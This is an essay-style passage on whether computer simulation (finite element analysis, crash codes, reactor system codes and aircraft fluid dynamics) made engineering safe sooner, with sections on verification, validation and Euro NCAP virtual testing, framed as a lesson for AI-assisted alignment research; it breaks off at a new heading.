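# Whether computer simulation made engineering safe sooner, and what that implies for AI-assisted alignment research

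## What computer simulation does in safety engineering

Computer simulation means calculating how a system behaves by solving the equations that describe it, instead of building and testing it. Aircraft makers and reactor designers adopted it in the 1950s, and car makers in the 1960s. All three industries took decades to become safe, and whether simulation shortened that time is an open question. One view is that it did, because engineers could try designs overnight that a workshop needed months to build. Another is that it mainly shifted the remaining danger to errors in models that nobody had checked. A third is that experiments and experience determined how quickly these industries became safe, regardless of what computers could do.

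AI has revived the question. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, and some researchers hope to do decades of it in much less time by having AI agents propose, run and assess much of the work. Engineering simulation is an earlier case of computers taking over slow work in fields where mistakes can kill people, and it has a long record.

### From equations to an answer

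Penn State's course notes, *Finite Element Analysis*, use the example of a flat aluminium bar 10 inches long and half an inch thick. The bar tapers from 2 inches wide at one end, which is fixed to a wall, to 1 inch at the free end, which is pulled with a force of 1,000 pounds. The problem is to find how far the bar stretches. The notes divide it into five pieces, but two are enough to show the method.

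The equation is the same as for a spring, where force equals stiffness times stretch. For a straight strip of metal, the stiffness is E × width × thickness ÷ length. E is the material data and measures how strongly the material resists stretching. For aluminium it is 10.4 million pounds per square inch. The wall and the pull are the boundary conditions, which fix what happens at the edges of the model. The analyst cuts the bar into two 5-inch elements and treats each as a straight strip of its own average width, 1.75 inches and 1.25 inches. Their stiffnesses are 1.82 and 1.30 thousand pounds per thousandth of an inch.

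Two unknowns remain: u₁, the movement of the joint between the elements, and u₂, the movement of the free end. The forces have to balance at both places:

1.82 u₁ = 1.30 (u₂ − u₁)

1.30 (u₂ − u₁) = 1

The solution is u₁ = 0.549 and u₂ = 1.319 thousandths of an inch. Calculus gives the exact stretch as 1.333, so this crude two-piece model is within about 1%. In a real structure each joint connects to many others and the program must solve all the equations together, so the method became practical only with computers. Clough and Wilson (1999) recall in *Early Finite Element Research at Berkeley* that the machine at Berkeley in 1957 could handle about 40 equations at once.

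Interpreting the results takes more care than producing them. The calculation also gives the stress, or force per unit area, in each element, and stress determines whether metal breaks.

| Elements | Stretch (thousandths of an inch) | Highest stress (pounds per square inch) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.282 | 1,333 |
| 2 | 1.319 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1.326 | 1,714 |
| 5 | 1.331 | 1,818 |
| Exact | 1.333 | 2,000 |

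With two elements, the model gets the stretch almost right but underestimates the highest stress by 20%, because each element averages the stress over a region where it is rising. An engineer who checked only the stretch against a measurement would think the model was excellent. Clough met the same effect when a sceptical colleague challenged him to solve a textbook problem, a plate with an elliptical hole. The program calculated a peak stress of 564 at the edge of the hole, compared with a theoretical value of 700. A similar underestimate contributed to the sinking of the Sleipner A oil platform in 1991.

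Using smaller elements fixes this but takes more computation. In a three-dimensional example from the Penn State notes, the coarsest mesh gave a peak stress about 10% below the value the finer meshes converged to. The finest mesh took roughly 460 times as much computation as the coarsest.

### Four kinds of program

Finite element analysis extends the method just shown from bars to plates, shells and solid blocks. Jon Turner's group at Boeing developed it in 1952 and 1953, when beam theory failed to predict how delta wings vibrate. *An Historical Perspective on Boeing’s Influence on Dynamic Structural Analysis Numerical Simulation* (Castro, 2016) reprints Ray Clough's recollection that his results got closer to the laboratory measurements as he refined his mesh of triangles. Clough then applied the method to dams, where it displaced photoelasticity, a test in which engineers load a transparent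 model and read the stresses from the patterns that polarised light makes in it. Berkeley had used photoelasticity on the underground power plant of the Oroville Dam, and Clough and Wilson remember it as expensive and slow. Car makers adopted finite element analysis next. By 1967 Daimler-Benz had a model of half a saloon car with 443 elements, ten of which made up the roof, according to CADFEM's *Memories of Dr. Alfred Zimmer, who would have been 100 in 2020*. The company turned to the method only about a year before production, after the test department had run into difficulties.

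Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the space around an aircraft into a grid of cells and solves approximate equations of fluid flow that balance mass, momentum and energy in each one, so that whatever leaves a cell enters its neighbour. CFD is weakest at turbulence, whose eddies are much smaller than any practical cell, so most industrial codes solve for the averaged flow and add an approximate model of how the eddies affect it. Mani and Dorgan (2023), in *A Perspective on the State of Aerospace Computational Fluid Dynamics Technology*, date modern CFD from the early 1960s, when engineers began to calculate the lift of wings from heavily simplified equations. By the early 1980s McDonnell Douglas could solve the averaged equations on 80,000 grid points in a day, and it used the results for the engine inlets of the F/A-18 fighter. Wind tunnel tests need a physical model that can take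 months to design and build, although the data come quickly once the tunnel is running. Mani and Dorgan do not expect CFD to replace the wind tunnel in the foreseeable future. Tunnel measurements also contain errors from the walls, the model's supports and the difference in scale, and engineers now often use CFD to correct them.

A crash code is a finite element program that simulates a collision in very short time steps. The structure's stiffness keeps changing as metal folds and parts strike one another. At each step the program uses the forces on every node (a corner where elements meet) to calculate its acceleration, moves the nodes, and calculates the new forces. The step must be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, which for 5 millimetres of steel is about a millionth of a second. John Hallquist wrote DYNA3D, the ancestor of much of this software, at Lawrence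 Livermore National Laboratory in 1976. According to the Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation*, it was written to study nuclear bombs dropped at low altitude. German car makers adopted such codes in the 1980s, and the landmark was a 1986 calculation of a Volkswagen Polo's frontal impact. Scharnhorst's *FEM CRASH* (1988) described models of about 10,000 elements and 40,000 time steps. A supercomputer could run one overnight, before there was a prototype to crash.

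A reactor system code calculates flow, pressure and temperature through a whole reactor cooling circuit during an accident. The most important case is the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break in the circuit lets water escape from the reactor core. The engineer divides the circuit into "volumes", and the program tracks the water, steam and heat that pass between them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Satan's Code* (2011), by its historian Tom Wellock, describes a 1959 program that followed a single fuel rod and took minutes to produce one data point. It also reports that in the mid-1960s the reactor maker Westinghouse represented an entire plant by three volumes, since a finer division could take days to run. Mesina's *A History of RELAP Computer Codes* traces the main American series of codes from three volumes in 1966 to 20 in 1970 and up to 100 in 1973. Water and steam did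 not each get their own set of equations until RELAP5, begun in 1979. Unlike the other kinds of code, these were used in place of a test that nobody was going to run, breaking the main coolant pipe of a working power station.

### Checking a model

A calculation can go wrong in its mathematics or in its physics, and engineers have a separate check for each. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks, against measurements, that the equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use. *An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation* (Schwer, 2006) summarises five years of committee work on these terms at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In one verification method it describes, engineers invent a solution, work out which load would produce it, and check whether the program returns that solution when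 given the load. Verification also includes refining the mesh to see whether the answer settles.

The aluminium bar passes because the computed stretch settles at 1.333 thousandths of an inch as the elements shrink. If the wall is less rigid than the model assumes and gives by 0.3 thousandths under the load, a laboratory would measure 1.633. Refining the mesh would not correct the model's answer, because the model is correctly solving the wrong equations. Schwer's own example is an aircraft wing that the analyst treats as perfectly clamped to the fuselage, a condition that is easy to write into an equation but that no laboratory can build.

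The analyst can make the model give exactly 1.633 by lowering the stiffness of aluminium from 10.4 to about 8.5 million pounds per square inch. This is calibration, adjusting a model's parameters until it fits known measurements, and it does not validate the model. For a bar twice as long, with the same widths at its ends, the real stretch is 2.97 but the calibrated model gives 3.27, an error of 10%. The model fit the first bar only because the lower stiffness made up for the wall's effect on the stretch. Schwer's remedy for the wing is to build the joint separately, measure how much it gives, and put that figure into the model. The measurements on the whole wing have then not been used to fit the model, so they can still test it.

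The validated range of a model is the set of conditions over which somebody has compared it with measurements. For the bar, that would be one length and one load. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses a similar term, "domain of validation", for the region in which a model's results compare favourably with a reference. NASA's definition is looser because it accepts a more detailed simulation as the reference. The standard also recognises that analysts can run models outside that region. A program will usually return a number there too, and the user can't tell from the number alone that it is an extrapolation.

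A blind prediction is a calculation submitted before the person calculating knows the experimental result. The ASME guide calls for blind predictions in validation work. Schwer explains that modellers who have seen the result tend to tune towards it, and the comparison then measures how well the model can be made to match known data. The distinction between blind and non-blind calculations may be the most useful one for judging past claims about simulation, because a published plot of two matching curves looks the same in either case.

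These rules are recent. The aerospace profession published its guide for CFD in 1998, and ASME's committee approved its own for structures in 2006, about four decades after car and aircraft makers had begun to rely on the calculations. Engineers had compared models with tests before then, as Clough did in 1953, but they had no agreed account of which comparisons count. In 2006 the committee thought a step-by-step procedure was many years away, and the current version, ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in 2025, still offers a common language and general guidance.

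### Dating when a field became safe

Whether simulation shortened anything is a question about dates. Safety maturation is the passage from recognising a hazard to having a proven and routinely applied way of preventing it, and it has four stages:

- **Hazard recognised.** Someone has documented that a failure happens, or could, and the field accepts that it needs an answer.
- **Remedy known.** Someone has described or built a thing that ought to prevent the failure.
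- **Remedy proven.** Tests or service experience show that it works in conditions close to the real ones.
- **Remedy routine.** Nearly every new product has it, through law, standards or habit.

The date when a remedy was proven is the hardest to establish. By 1970 reactor makers had a remedy for the loss-of-coolant accident, emergency systems that would send water into the core. That year staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, found errors in a new 70-volume Westinghouse code, and the errors indicated that the company's system might fail. The discovery helped bring about public hearings in 1972. Yet Leeper (1973), in *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?*, wrote in a physics magazine that simulations, checked by a variety of experiments, provided assurance that the emergency systems would respond adequately. Leeper worked for Aerojet Nuclear in Idaho, where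 much of the code development took place. Wellock, looking back, describes the early codes as rudimentary and says that better ones took a huge further investment, which makes it very unlikely that the remedy was proven by 1973, as Leeper's account implies. Dates of proof therefore have to rest on what had been tested, and very little on how confident the specialists were.

### Finding, proving and discovering

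Simulation might shorten the time it takes to find a design, prove it safe, or discover a hazard nobody had thought of. Shortening one doesn't necessarily shorten the others. The last step of maturation, from proven to routine, depends mostly on law and cost.

Finding means searching for a remedy once the hazard is known. Fast calculation helps because most candidates fail, and rejecting them on a computer costs less than rejecting them in physical tests. Mani and Dorgan report that aircraft programmes used to test many shapes in the wind tunnel to pick one, but now design and optimise a whole configuration digitally and use the tunnel to validate it.

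Simulation has changed how engineers prove a design safe less where they can run a real test. The Computer History Museum notes that engineers explore options by simulation, but the definitive tests behind safety ratings still require smashing real cars. According to CADFEM's article, written by Zimmer's son, simulation has cut real crash tests to a minimum. Both can be true if most of the tests it replaced were part of the search for a design. Full-scale tests are impossible for dams and reactors, so engineers rely more on simulation to prove them safe. The first real job for Clough and Wilson's program was Norfork Dam in Arkansas, which had a vertical crack near its middle. The analysis indicated that the dam was safe with the crack in it, and this calculation served as the proof because nobody could load the dam to destruction. This is a problem across the whole subject, because engineers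 rely most on simulation as proof where they have the least data to validate it.

Discovery is the hardest of the three to credit to a computer. A program simulates only the physics and the accident that its user put in, so it can reveal unexpected consequences of those but not a mechanism that nobody included. Flight tests, for example, revealed "wing drop", a sudden loss of lift on one side, in the F/A-18E/F fighter, and engineers then used CFD to help diagnose it. A possible failure did come to light through the Westinghouse code, but the regulator's staff found it by catching errors in the code, which had been built to answer whether emergency cooling would work.

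## The case that simulation sped up safety work, from car crash design

Car crash design is probably the best evidence that simulation can speed up safety work. Designers learn by trying a design, watching it fail, working out why, and trying again. How good the car gets before production depends largely on how many times they can do this. A project can make only a few attempts if each one requires building and wrecking a prototype, but it can make hundreds if each takes a night on a computer.

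Stefan Thomke, a management scientist at Harvard Business School, has applied this argument to several industries. INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998) describes his research on integrated circuits, where firms could sometimes gain from getting a prototype wrong the first time. Simulation and fast prototyping make mistakes cheap, so firms benefit from making them early, and they have to decide when to switch from one kind of experiment to the other. *The crash in the machine* (Thomke, Holzner and Gholami, 1999) applies the argument to cars and describes how simulated accidents help manufacturers develop safer cars "more quickly and efficiently".

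### From reactor walls to a Volkswagen

In the 1970s, engineers modelled a crashing car as a set of weights joined by springs. To learn how each spring would crush, they had to crush the real part in a laboratory, so they couldn't model a part before it was built. A finite element crash code needs only the shape of the car and the properties of its materials, which lets engineers simulate a crash while the car exists only as drawings.

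Like DYNA3D, the bomb program, PAM-CRASH grew out of research unrelated to cars, in its case on aerospace and nuclear problems. Eberhard Haug, a co-founder of the software company ESI Group, dates the car industry's interest to 30 May 1978, when the company presented a simulation of a military fighter crashing into a nuclear power plant. German car makers at the meeting, held by the German engineers' association in Stuttgart, realised that the same technique might replace some of their own destructive tests. The two problems are similar because in both a thin metal shell folds up against something much stiffer. *Finite element crash simulations and impact-induced injuries* (Mackerle, 1999) lists 390 publications from 1980 to 1998, including studies of aircraft hitting reactor buildings as well as work on bumpers, windscreens and seat belts.

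Over the next few years the German makers progressed from simulating single parts to simulating assemblies, then quarters and halves of a car body. All seven (Audi, BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz, Opel, Porsche and Volkswagen) then tested two commercial codes in a joint project, and one of the two became PAM-CRASH. By 1986 the program could simulate the frontal impact of a complete Volkswagen Polo body overnight. The model had 5,555 shell elements, which represent sheet metal, and 106 beams. Two years later, Scharnhorst's models had nearly twice as many elements.

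The Polo calculation is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. ESI's pictures pair the simulation, captioned 1985, with real crash tests from 1984, so Volkswagen had already crashed the car and the calculation was not a blind prediction. It showed for the first time that a program could reproduce the crash of a whole car body in one night, but not that it could have predicted the result. Lugt, Chen and Deshpande (1987), in *Passenger Car Frontal Barrier Simulation Using Nonlinear Finite Element Methods*, used PAM-CRASH to simulate a 30 mph crash into a barrier. They also compared the simulation with a test, looking at the crumpled shape and at how the force on the barrier rose as the car deformed.

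### Why one run a day mattered

Haug thought the breakthrough came when the wait between runs fell to a day or less, because engineers could then improve a body structure step by step. An engineer might see in the morning that a beam in front of the cabin had buckled too early, thicken it during the day, and submit the new version in the evening. Each change depends on understanding the last result, so running more simulations in parallel can't replace getting each result quickly.

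Scharnhorst reported that an ordinary computer of the time would have needed many days for a run that a supercomputer finished overnight. If "many days" means a week, a team with three months to settle the body structure gets 13 successive attempts. With an overnight run every working day, it gets 65. These attempts also come before a prototype exists, when the design is presumably still easy to change.

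Computers have become far faster since then, but a crash simulation still takes about as long. According to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026), a complex one needs around 30 hours on roughly 300 processors. Engineers have used the extra speed to add detail. Today's models have millions of elements, according to ESI. A model with 5 million has nearly 900 times as many as the Polo's, so its elements' edges are about 30 times shorter. The time step depends on the smallest element, so it has to shrink in proportion. The whole calculation therefore takes about 26,000 times as much work.

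Carmakers also run far more simulations than they used to. BMW ran around 90,000 crash simulations for its latest 7 Series. At one a night, these would have taken almost 250 years, so the great majority must have run in parallel. This lets a team test many variants of a design against many kinds of crash. But an engineer refining a single idea through successive full-size simulations gets no more attempts per week than Volkswagen's engineers had in 1986.

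### What engineers can see in a simulated crash

A crash lasts about a tenth of a second. Engineers can see from the wreck where each part ended up, but it is much harder to work out the order in which the parts failed. Cameras can't see through the bodywork, and sensors take measurements only where they are attached. A simulation stores the movement of every part and the forces on it throughout the crash. BMW's engineers can replay and enlarge the deformation of any component, or hide the bumper and engine to watch the beam behind them begin to fold.

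In a simulation, engineers can also change one thing at a time, such as thickening a panel by half a millimetre, and keep everything else identical. Between two physical tests, the position of the dummy, the belt and the welds always vary a little. *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, by Klug, Ressi and colleagues, describes trials for Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for consumers. When the laboratory repeated one test with a large male dummy, a measure of shin injury exceeded half its limit in one run and stayed below half in the others. A team comparing two designs with one test each could easily mistake this kind of scatter for an improvement. For simulations, Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) requires manufacturers to keep the computing the same too, with the same software version, numerical precision and division of the model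 among processors in all their runs.

The third advantage is that simulation can estimate injury inside the human body. Engineers can't test living people at speeds that cause injury, so they use dummies, which measure forces and accelerations at a limited number of points. Mackerle notes that finite element models can calculate stresses inside the body or a single organ, which researchers can relate to tissue damage. It is much harder to check these calculations than to check whether a simulated beam folds in the right place.

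### Whether car development became faster

People in the industry have little doubt that simulation helped. For *The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D*, Spethmann, Thomke and Herstatt (2006) interviewed 29 experts from the major German car makers and American universities. They divided the history of crash simulation into five phases, each of which profoundly changed either productivity or the ability to solve problems. The interviews are useful evidence of how engineers worked, but specialists in a tool are likely to think well of it, and interviews can't show how long the same cars would have taken to develop without simulation.

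A larger survey had mixed results. Thomke and Takahiro Fujimoto of the University of Tokyo extended two earlier studies to cover 72 car projects from the United States, Europe and Japan between 1980 and 1999. They compared the projects' engineering hours and the time from first concept to first sale. *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, Thomke's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that in the late 1990s American and European firms had more advanced software than Japanese firms, and crash models with more elements. Yet the Japanese lead in development performance, which had narrowed by the early 1990s, widened again. This suggests that better simulation was not enough for American and European firms to catch up.

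Timing seems to be part of the explanation. Some Japanese firms simulated their first crash only months after they began to lay out the vehicle, and firms elsewhere started months later than that. The early Japanese models were probably far from perfect, but using them made engineers find problems and talk to one another while the design was still easy to change. Japanese engineers also did more of the computer work themselves. Western firms employed more software specialists, who were not expert designers and tended to separate the engineers from the details of the design. A crude model that the designer ran early was therefore more useful than a detailed one that a specialist ran late. This fits the argument about learning fairly well, since learning depends on how soon a team can start failing and whether the people who see the failures can act on them.

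The findings on prototypes fit the case less well. Manufacturers had bought simulation partly to save money on physical cars, yet the number of prototypes per project did not fall significantly. Thomke suggests that the savings may have come in later projects, outside the sample, or that stricter crash regulations may have added tests that would have required even more prototypes without simulation. Thomke's interviews also suggested a third reason, that when managers paid for more simulations, engineers built more physical prototypes to verify them.

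Thomke thinks much of this checking was wasteful in crashworthiness, because engineers were slow to trust reliable results. That may be so, but engineers' doubts about some other virtual tests proved well founded, and a team can't know which simulations to trust until it has compared them with real tests. A fair estimate of the speed-up therefore has to subtract the time spent checking simulations from the time they saved in the search for a design.

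BMW's history suggests that the savings came eventually. In the late 1990s the company was selling fewer cars of each model and needed to develop models faster. It wanted to test "virtual cars" during design, but had to reorganise how its departments worked together before this brought benefits. SIMULIA reports in *Predictive Crashworthiness Simulation in a Virtual Design Process without Hardware Testing* that after 2006 BMW moved towards a process that would largely eliminate physical prototypes. SIMULIA supplied the software, so its account is partly advertising, and it describes what BMW aimed to do. A history of fifty years of crash simulation by the engineering association NAFEMS (2024) found that all the major manufacturers still combine simulation with physical testing.

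None of these studies measures safety itself. The Computer History Museum credits seat belts and knowledge from simulations for much of the fall in American road deaths, but design histories alone can't support that claim.

### Comparing designs and meeting a limit

Simulation helped designers for decades before any authority accepted it as proof. Frank Bauer, who heads BMW's virtual work on crash protection, says simulation used to be a rough tool "for comparison purposes only" and has become a reliable source of absolute figures. A model that is good enough for comparing designs can still be unsuitable for producing absolute figures.

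Suppose a model underestimates by 15% how far a seat belt compresses the driver's chest, and the limit is 42 millimetres. For two designs that would really produce 48 and 44 millimetres, the model predicts 40.8 and 37.4. An engineer could still use it to pick the better design, but one who used it to certify them would pass both, although both exceed the limit. The comparison works because the model's error is similar for both designs and largely cancels. It is less dependable when the designs differ a lot, for instance if one is steel and the other aluminium, because the errors may then differ too.

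This is why the search for safer designs can speed up while proving them safe remains slow. The gap may last for decades. *20 Years of Crash Simulation at Opel* describes simulation as a main driver of the company's safety development, but still lists fully predictive simulation as needing further work.

### Simulated crashes in ratings and approvals

Euro NCAP first used simulation in its ratings in 2009, to set up physical tests of pedestrian protection. Its *VTC Simulation and Assessment Protocol* (2023) introduced simulated crashes for the people inside the car, starting with far-side impacts, in which something hits the side away from the driver and throws the driver towards the middle of the car. From 2024 manufacturers had to submit the results, but Euro NCAP only monitored them. Since January 2026 it has awarded points for simulated far-side and frontal impacts. Euro NCAP's *Crash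 Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) and *Crash Protection Side Impact Protocol* (2026) divide the points as follows.

| Impact | Full-scale crashes | Sled tests | Simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Side | 27 | 0 | 8 | 35 |

Euro NCAP bases 13 of 75 points on simulation, to cover more situations without adding physical tests. For the driver in the frontal assessment, a manufacturer tests two combinations of speed and dummy size on a sled and simulates three more, so that the assessment covers a small woman and a large man as well as an average man.

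The manufacturer runs the simulations, and Euro NCAP never needs to see the model. It relies on a checking procedure instead:

1. The manufacturer calibrates its model in advance, using tests of materials, components and sleds.
2. It submits results for all the required cases at least two weeks before the physical validation tests. From then on it may not alter the model.
3. It has two of the cases tested on a sled. This is a platform that carries the car's body shell, seats, belts and airbags and reproduces the deceleration of a crash.
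4. Euro NCAP compares the simulated and measured results. If they agree well enough, the simulated cases count towards the rating.

Agreement has two parts. The first is a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the measured and simulated curves match over time, such as those for head acceleration. It must exceed 0.5 for each of the main sensors. The second part compares injury values, but only where the measured value is at least half the limit for that injury. Euro NCAP divides the measured and simulated values by the limit, and the two ratios must differ by less than 30 percentage points. This tolerance is wide enough that, with a limit of 42 millimetres for chest compression, a model could predict 30 where the sled test measured 42 and still pass that part of the check.

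Other checks cover the calculation itself. Analysts can add artificial mass to the smallest elements, which slows the sound waves in them and lets the program take longer time steps. Euro NCAP limits this added mass to 5% of the model's mass. Simplified elements can distort in a zigzag pattern that the program does not register as strain. Crash codes add an artificial resistance to prevent this, and the energy it absorbs must stay below 10% of the model's internal energy.

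Step 2 is not quite a blind prediction for frontal impacts, because manufacturers know in advance which two cases the sled tests will cover. They could run those tests privately and tune the model to them. For far-side impacts, Euro NCAP now picks two of the eight cases at random, and Klug and colleagues expect it to do the same for frontal impacts by 2029. If a model fails, the manufacturer may be allowed to correct details such as the dummy's starting position and run the two cases again. If the model still fails, only physical sled tests count.

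The frontal trials were fairly encouraging, except for the legs. Klug and colleagues compared simulations with sled tests of two vehicles in Europe and checked the results against three more in China. The agreement scores for head, chest and pelvis acceleration were all above 0.5 and mostly above 0.6, but those for the knees and shins were poor. The simulations greatly overestimated the load on the lower shin in one European vehicle and greatly underestimated the only high load in the other. The researchers could not tell how much of the discrepancy came from the car model, the dummy model or scatter in the tests. Euro NCAP therefore left the lower leg out of the simulated assessment for now. Manufacturers get those points by default unless a physical test shows an excessive load.

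The sled holds the body shell rigid, so nothing crumples or pushes into the cabin. The new procedure checks how well seats, belts and airbags protect people of different sizes, given a deceleration that the manufacturer supplies. The Polo calculation was about how the car's structure folds, and that still has to be tested in a full-scale crash.

Germany has gone a little further in allowing simulation for official approval. BMW announced in February 2026 that the federal motor transport authority now accepts its simulations as equivalent to certain physical tests, after the inspection company TÜV SÜD audited the method. BMW had been refining its virtual crash tests against physical ones for around twenty years, and it still needs physical tests for the rest of the approval.

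American rules differ because manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA (2020), the federal road safety agency, restated its position that the test procedures in its safety standards govern the agency's own compliance testing. Manufacturers therefore appear free to rely on simulation when they certify a car. But that doesn't make a simulation equivalent to the official test, and the car still has to pass if the agency decides to crash one.

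Crash design is good evidence that simulation speeds up the search for safer designs, although the size of the gain is uncertain and depended heavily on how firms organised the work. It is weaker evidence on whether simulation can replace tests as proof, because so far car makers have used it where they could also run the test. Klug and colleagues point out that a laboratory can reproduce every dummy simulation in the current Euro NCAP procedure if someone doubts it. Euro NCAP plans to add scored simulations with models of the human body by 2029, and no matching crash test is possible for those.

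## What fluid dynamics codes saved in aircraft design and what still needed tests

Aircraft designers use wind tunnels much as car designers use crash tests, and Boeing has published figures showing how much less it needed wind tunnels once it had computational fluid dynamics (CFD). The best-known figures come from Michael Garrett, who was responsible for the performance of Boeing's airliners. He told a US Senate subcommittee that the company tested 77 wings in wind tunnels to arrive at the shape of the 767 in 1980, and 11 for the 787 twenty-five years later (Garrett 2006, *Testimony of Michael Garrett*). Boeing's chart also has values of 38, 18 and 11 for the airliners in between (the 757, 737-300, 777 and 737 Next Generation), but the testimony doesn't specify which aircraft these values belong to.

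Boeing has given different figures for how many wings it tested for the 767. In a press release from the start of the 787 programme, Boeing (2003) said it had tested "more than 50" and expected to test no more than a dozen for the new aircraft. The company may have counted differently on the two occasions, but the number fell by more than three-quarters on either count.

### Designing a wing on a computer

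Boeing's codes became more realistic as computers grew. Each new kind kept more of the physics of real air, and needed more computation.

| Method | What it represents | Boeing's main codes |
|---|---|---|
| Panel methods | Smooth flow without friction or shock waves | PANAIR, A502 |
| Potential flow with a boundary layer | Shock waves as well, and friction in a thin layer at the skin | FLO22 with A411, TRANAIR |
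| Averaged flow equations | Friction and turbulence throughout the flow, using an approximate turbulence model | TLNS3D, CFL3D, OVERFLOW |

McDonnell Douglas was already solving the averaged equations for engine inlets in the early 1980s, but Raj, in *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design*, says computers and algorithms were not good enough to use them routinely in aircraft design until the 1990s. Older kinds of code stayed in use. Tinoco (2009), in *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications*, reports that Boeing ran TRANAIR, one of the older kinds, tens of thousands of times a year, and a code for the averaged equations only thousands of times.

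Tinoco, who worked on computational fluid dynamics (CFD) at Boeing, says that "desperation" drove its use. In the 1980s, designers shaped wings by trial and error and could no longer meet their targets for drag at high speed. They turned to inverse design, in which an engineer specifies the air pressures they want on the wing and the program computes a shape that produces them. Boeing designed the 777 and the 737 Next Generation this way. When inverse design also fell short on a four-engine aircraft in the 1990s, engineers had the program vary the shape to reduce drag, a method they also used on the 787.

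This kind of search mostly needs accurate differences between designs, as in the early years of crash simulation. Boeing's engineers added the same constant to all of a code's drag values, then checked whether the code correctly predicted the change in drag from one shape to the next. Two codes could predict different levels of drag and still agree on which wing was better and by how much. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) shows the number of CFD runs rising about sixtyfold while the number of wings tested fell.

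Computers account for only part of the fall. Aerodynamicists understood flow near the speed of sound much better in 2005 than in 1980, and they could learn from the wings Boeing had already built. The saving is also hard to see in the time airliners took to reach service. The 767 took about four years from launch to its first passengers, while the 787 took more than seven, mainly because of trouble with manufacturing and suppliers. CFD may well still have cut months from the design of the 787's wing.

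### Why total tunnel time fell less

Boeing (2004) still planned more than 15,000 hours of wind tunnel time for the 787, or about 20 months in a single tunnel running day and night. In *CFD*, Anderson (2012) reports that total hours fell by 25% for the 777 and 30% for the 787. The overall fall is about 48% if the 787 figure is relative to the 777, or 30% if it is relative to the 767. Both are much smaller than the 86% fall in the number of wings tested.

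Engineers use wind tunnels for much more than choosing a wing. That choice is part of designing the aircraft's shape for cruise, which Malik and Bushnell (2012) estimate is less than 20% of the aerodynamic work on a large airliner. Their report, *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D*, collects the views of experts from industry, universities and government laboratories. It gives a figure of between 500,000 and a million wind tunnel data points for a new design. Engineers need these to calculate the loads on the structure, design the controls and program flight simulators. The data have to cover every combination of speed, angle, flap setting and control position that the aircraft might meet, including during engine failures and icing.

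This part of the work has grown because aircraft with computerised flight controls, and with systems that move the control surfaces to relieve the load on the wing, need more detailed data than older aircraft did. Manufacturers of large airliners have also generally stopped building prototypes and expect to certify a new aircraft within a year of its first flight, so they need accurate predictions before that flight.

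Wind tunnels are cheaper than CFD when engineers need many results. According to Ball (2003), in *The Impact of Computational Fluid Dynamics On Commercial Aircraft Development*, most of the cost of a tunnel test comes before the first measurement, whereas the thousandth CFD run costs about as much as the first. Ball puts one detailed solution in 2003 at 600 processor-hours. At that rate, 500,000 solutions would have needed 300 million processor-hours, or more than three years on the 10,000-processor machine that Ball hoped to have one day.

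Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) worked best where engineers needed only a few results for each design. Ball's chart of tests on nacelles, the housings around the engines, marks the installation of two later engines on the 777 as "CFD only". Boeing saved about $150,000 for each configuration it didn't test in the wind tunnel.

Wind tunnel closures are a poor measure of how much testing CFD replaced. NASA's Langley Research Center closed 22 tunnels between 1980 and 2012, but Malik and Bushnell give several reasons besides CFD for the closures. The United States was developing fewer new aircraft, the tunnels were old and expensive to run, and NASA had begun to charge for their use.

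### Attached and separated flow

At cruise, air mostly follows the surface of the wing, which engineers call attached flow. Friction slows the air only in the boundary layer, a thin film next to the skin, so the details of turbulence have a limited effect on the pressures that hold the aircraft up. As the wing tilts up more steeply, the air in the boundary layer has to move from low pressure near the front of the wing into much higher pressure behind. Friction has already slowed this air, and at some point it can't keep going. It breaks away from the surface and leaves a region of large, unsteady eddies, called separated flow. When the flow has separated over enough of the wing, tilting the wing further reduces lift, and the wing has stalled.

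Codes that solve for the averaged flow have trouble predicting separation because averaging loses information. The equations contain products of speeds, and the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. If the air at some point moves at 8 metres per second half the time and 12 the other half, its average speed is 10, and 10 squared is 100. But the average of the squares, 64 and 144, is 104. The difference of 4 is the effect of turbulence, which the turbulence model has to estimate because it can't be calculated from the averaged equations alone. Engineers tuned these models largely on simple flows, and the flow in a separated region can be very different.

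Malik and Bushnell give the example of a four-engine airliner pulling up at its maximum design speed, with its wings carrying about two and a half times the aircraft's weight. The calculated pressures matched the wind tunnel measurements fairly well on the inner wing, where the flow was mostly attached, but less well towards the tip, where more of it had separated. Engineers have to design the structure to survive this condition. Airliners also meet separated flow at low speed with the flaps out, and when turbulence or a mistake takes them outside their normal range of flight.

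Stall is where an error in the calculation affects safety most directly. An aircraft's lift is

L = ½ ρ V² S C,

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient, which rises with the angle of the wing until the stall. The slowest possible speed in level flight is the one at which the largest value of C just supports the weight W:

V(stall) = √(2W / (ρ S C(max))).

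If a program overestimates an aircraft's maximum lift coefficient by 5%, the real stall speed is about 2.5% higher than the calculated one, or 123 knots instead of 120. American rules require a twin-engine jet to climb away from take-off at a speed at least 13% above its stall speed. The 5% error uses up almost a fifth of that margin, before any gust or piloting error.

Most of the wings that Boeing no longer had to test were designs meant to reduce drag at cruise, which mainly saves fuel. Safety-related tests therefore probably fell by much less than the drop from 77 to 11 suggests. But CFD did help with some of them. *Recent Applications of CFD to the Design of Boeing Commercial Transports* (Ball, 2009) describes how Boeing calculated where water droplets would strike the 787 and what shapes of ice they would form. Boeing then made plastic copies of the ice, fixed them to a wind tunnel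 model, and measured how they changed the handling and maximum lift.

### When many groups calculate the same aircraft

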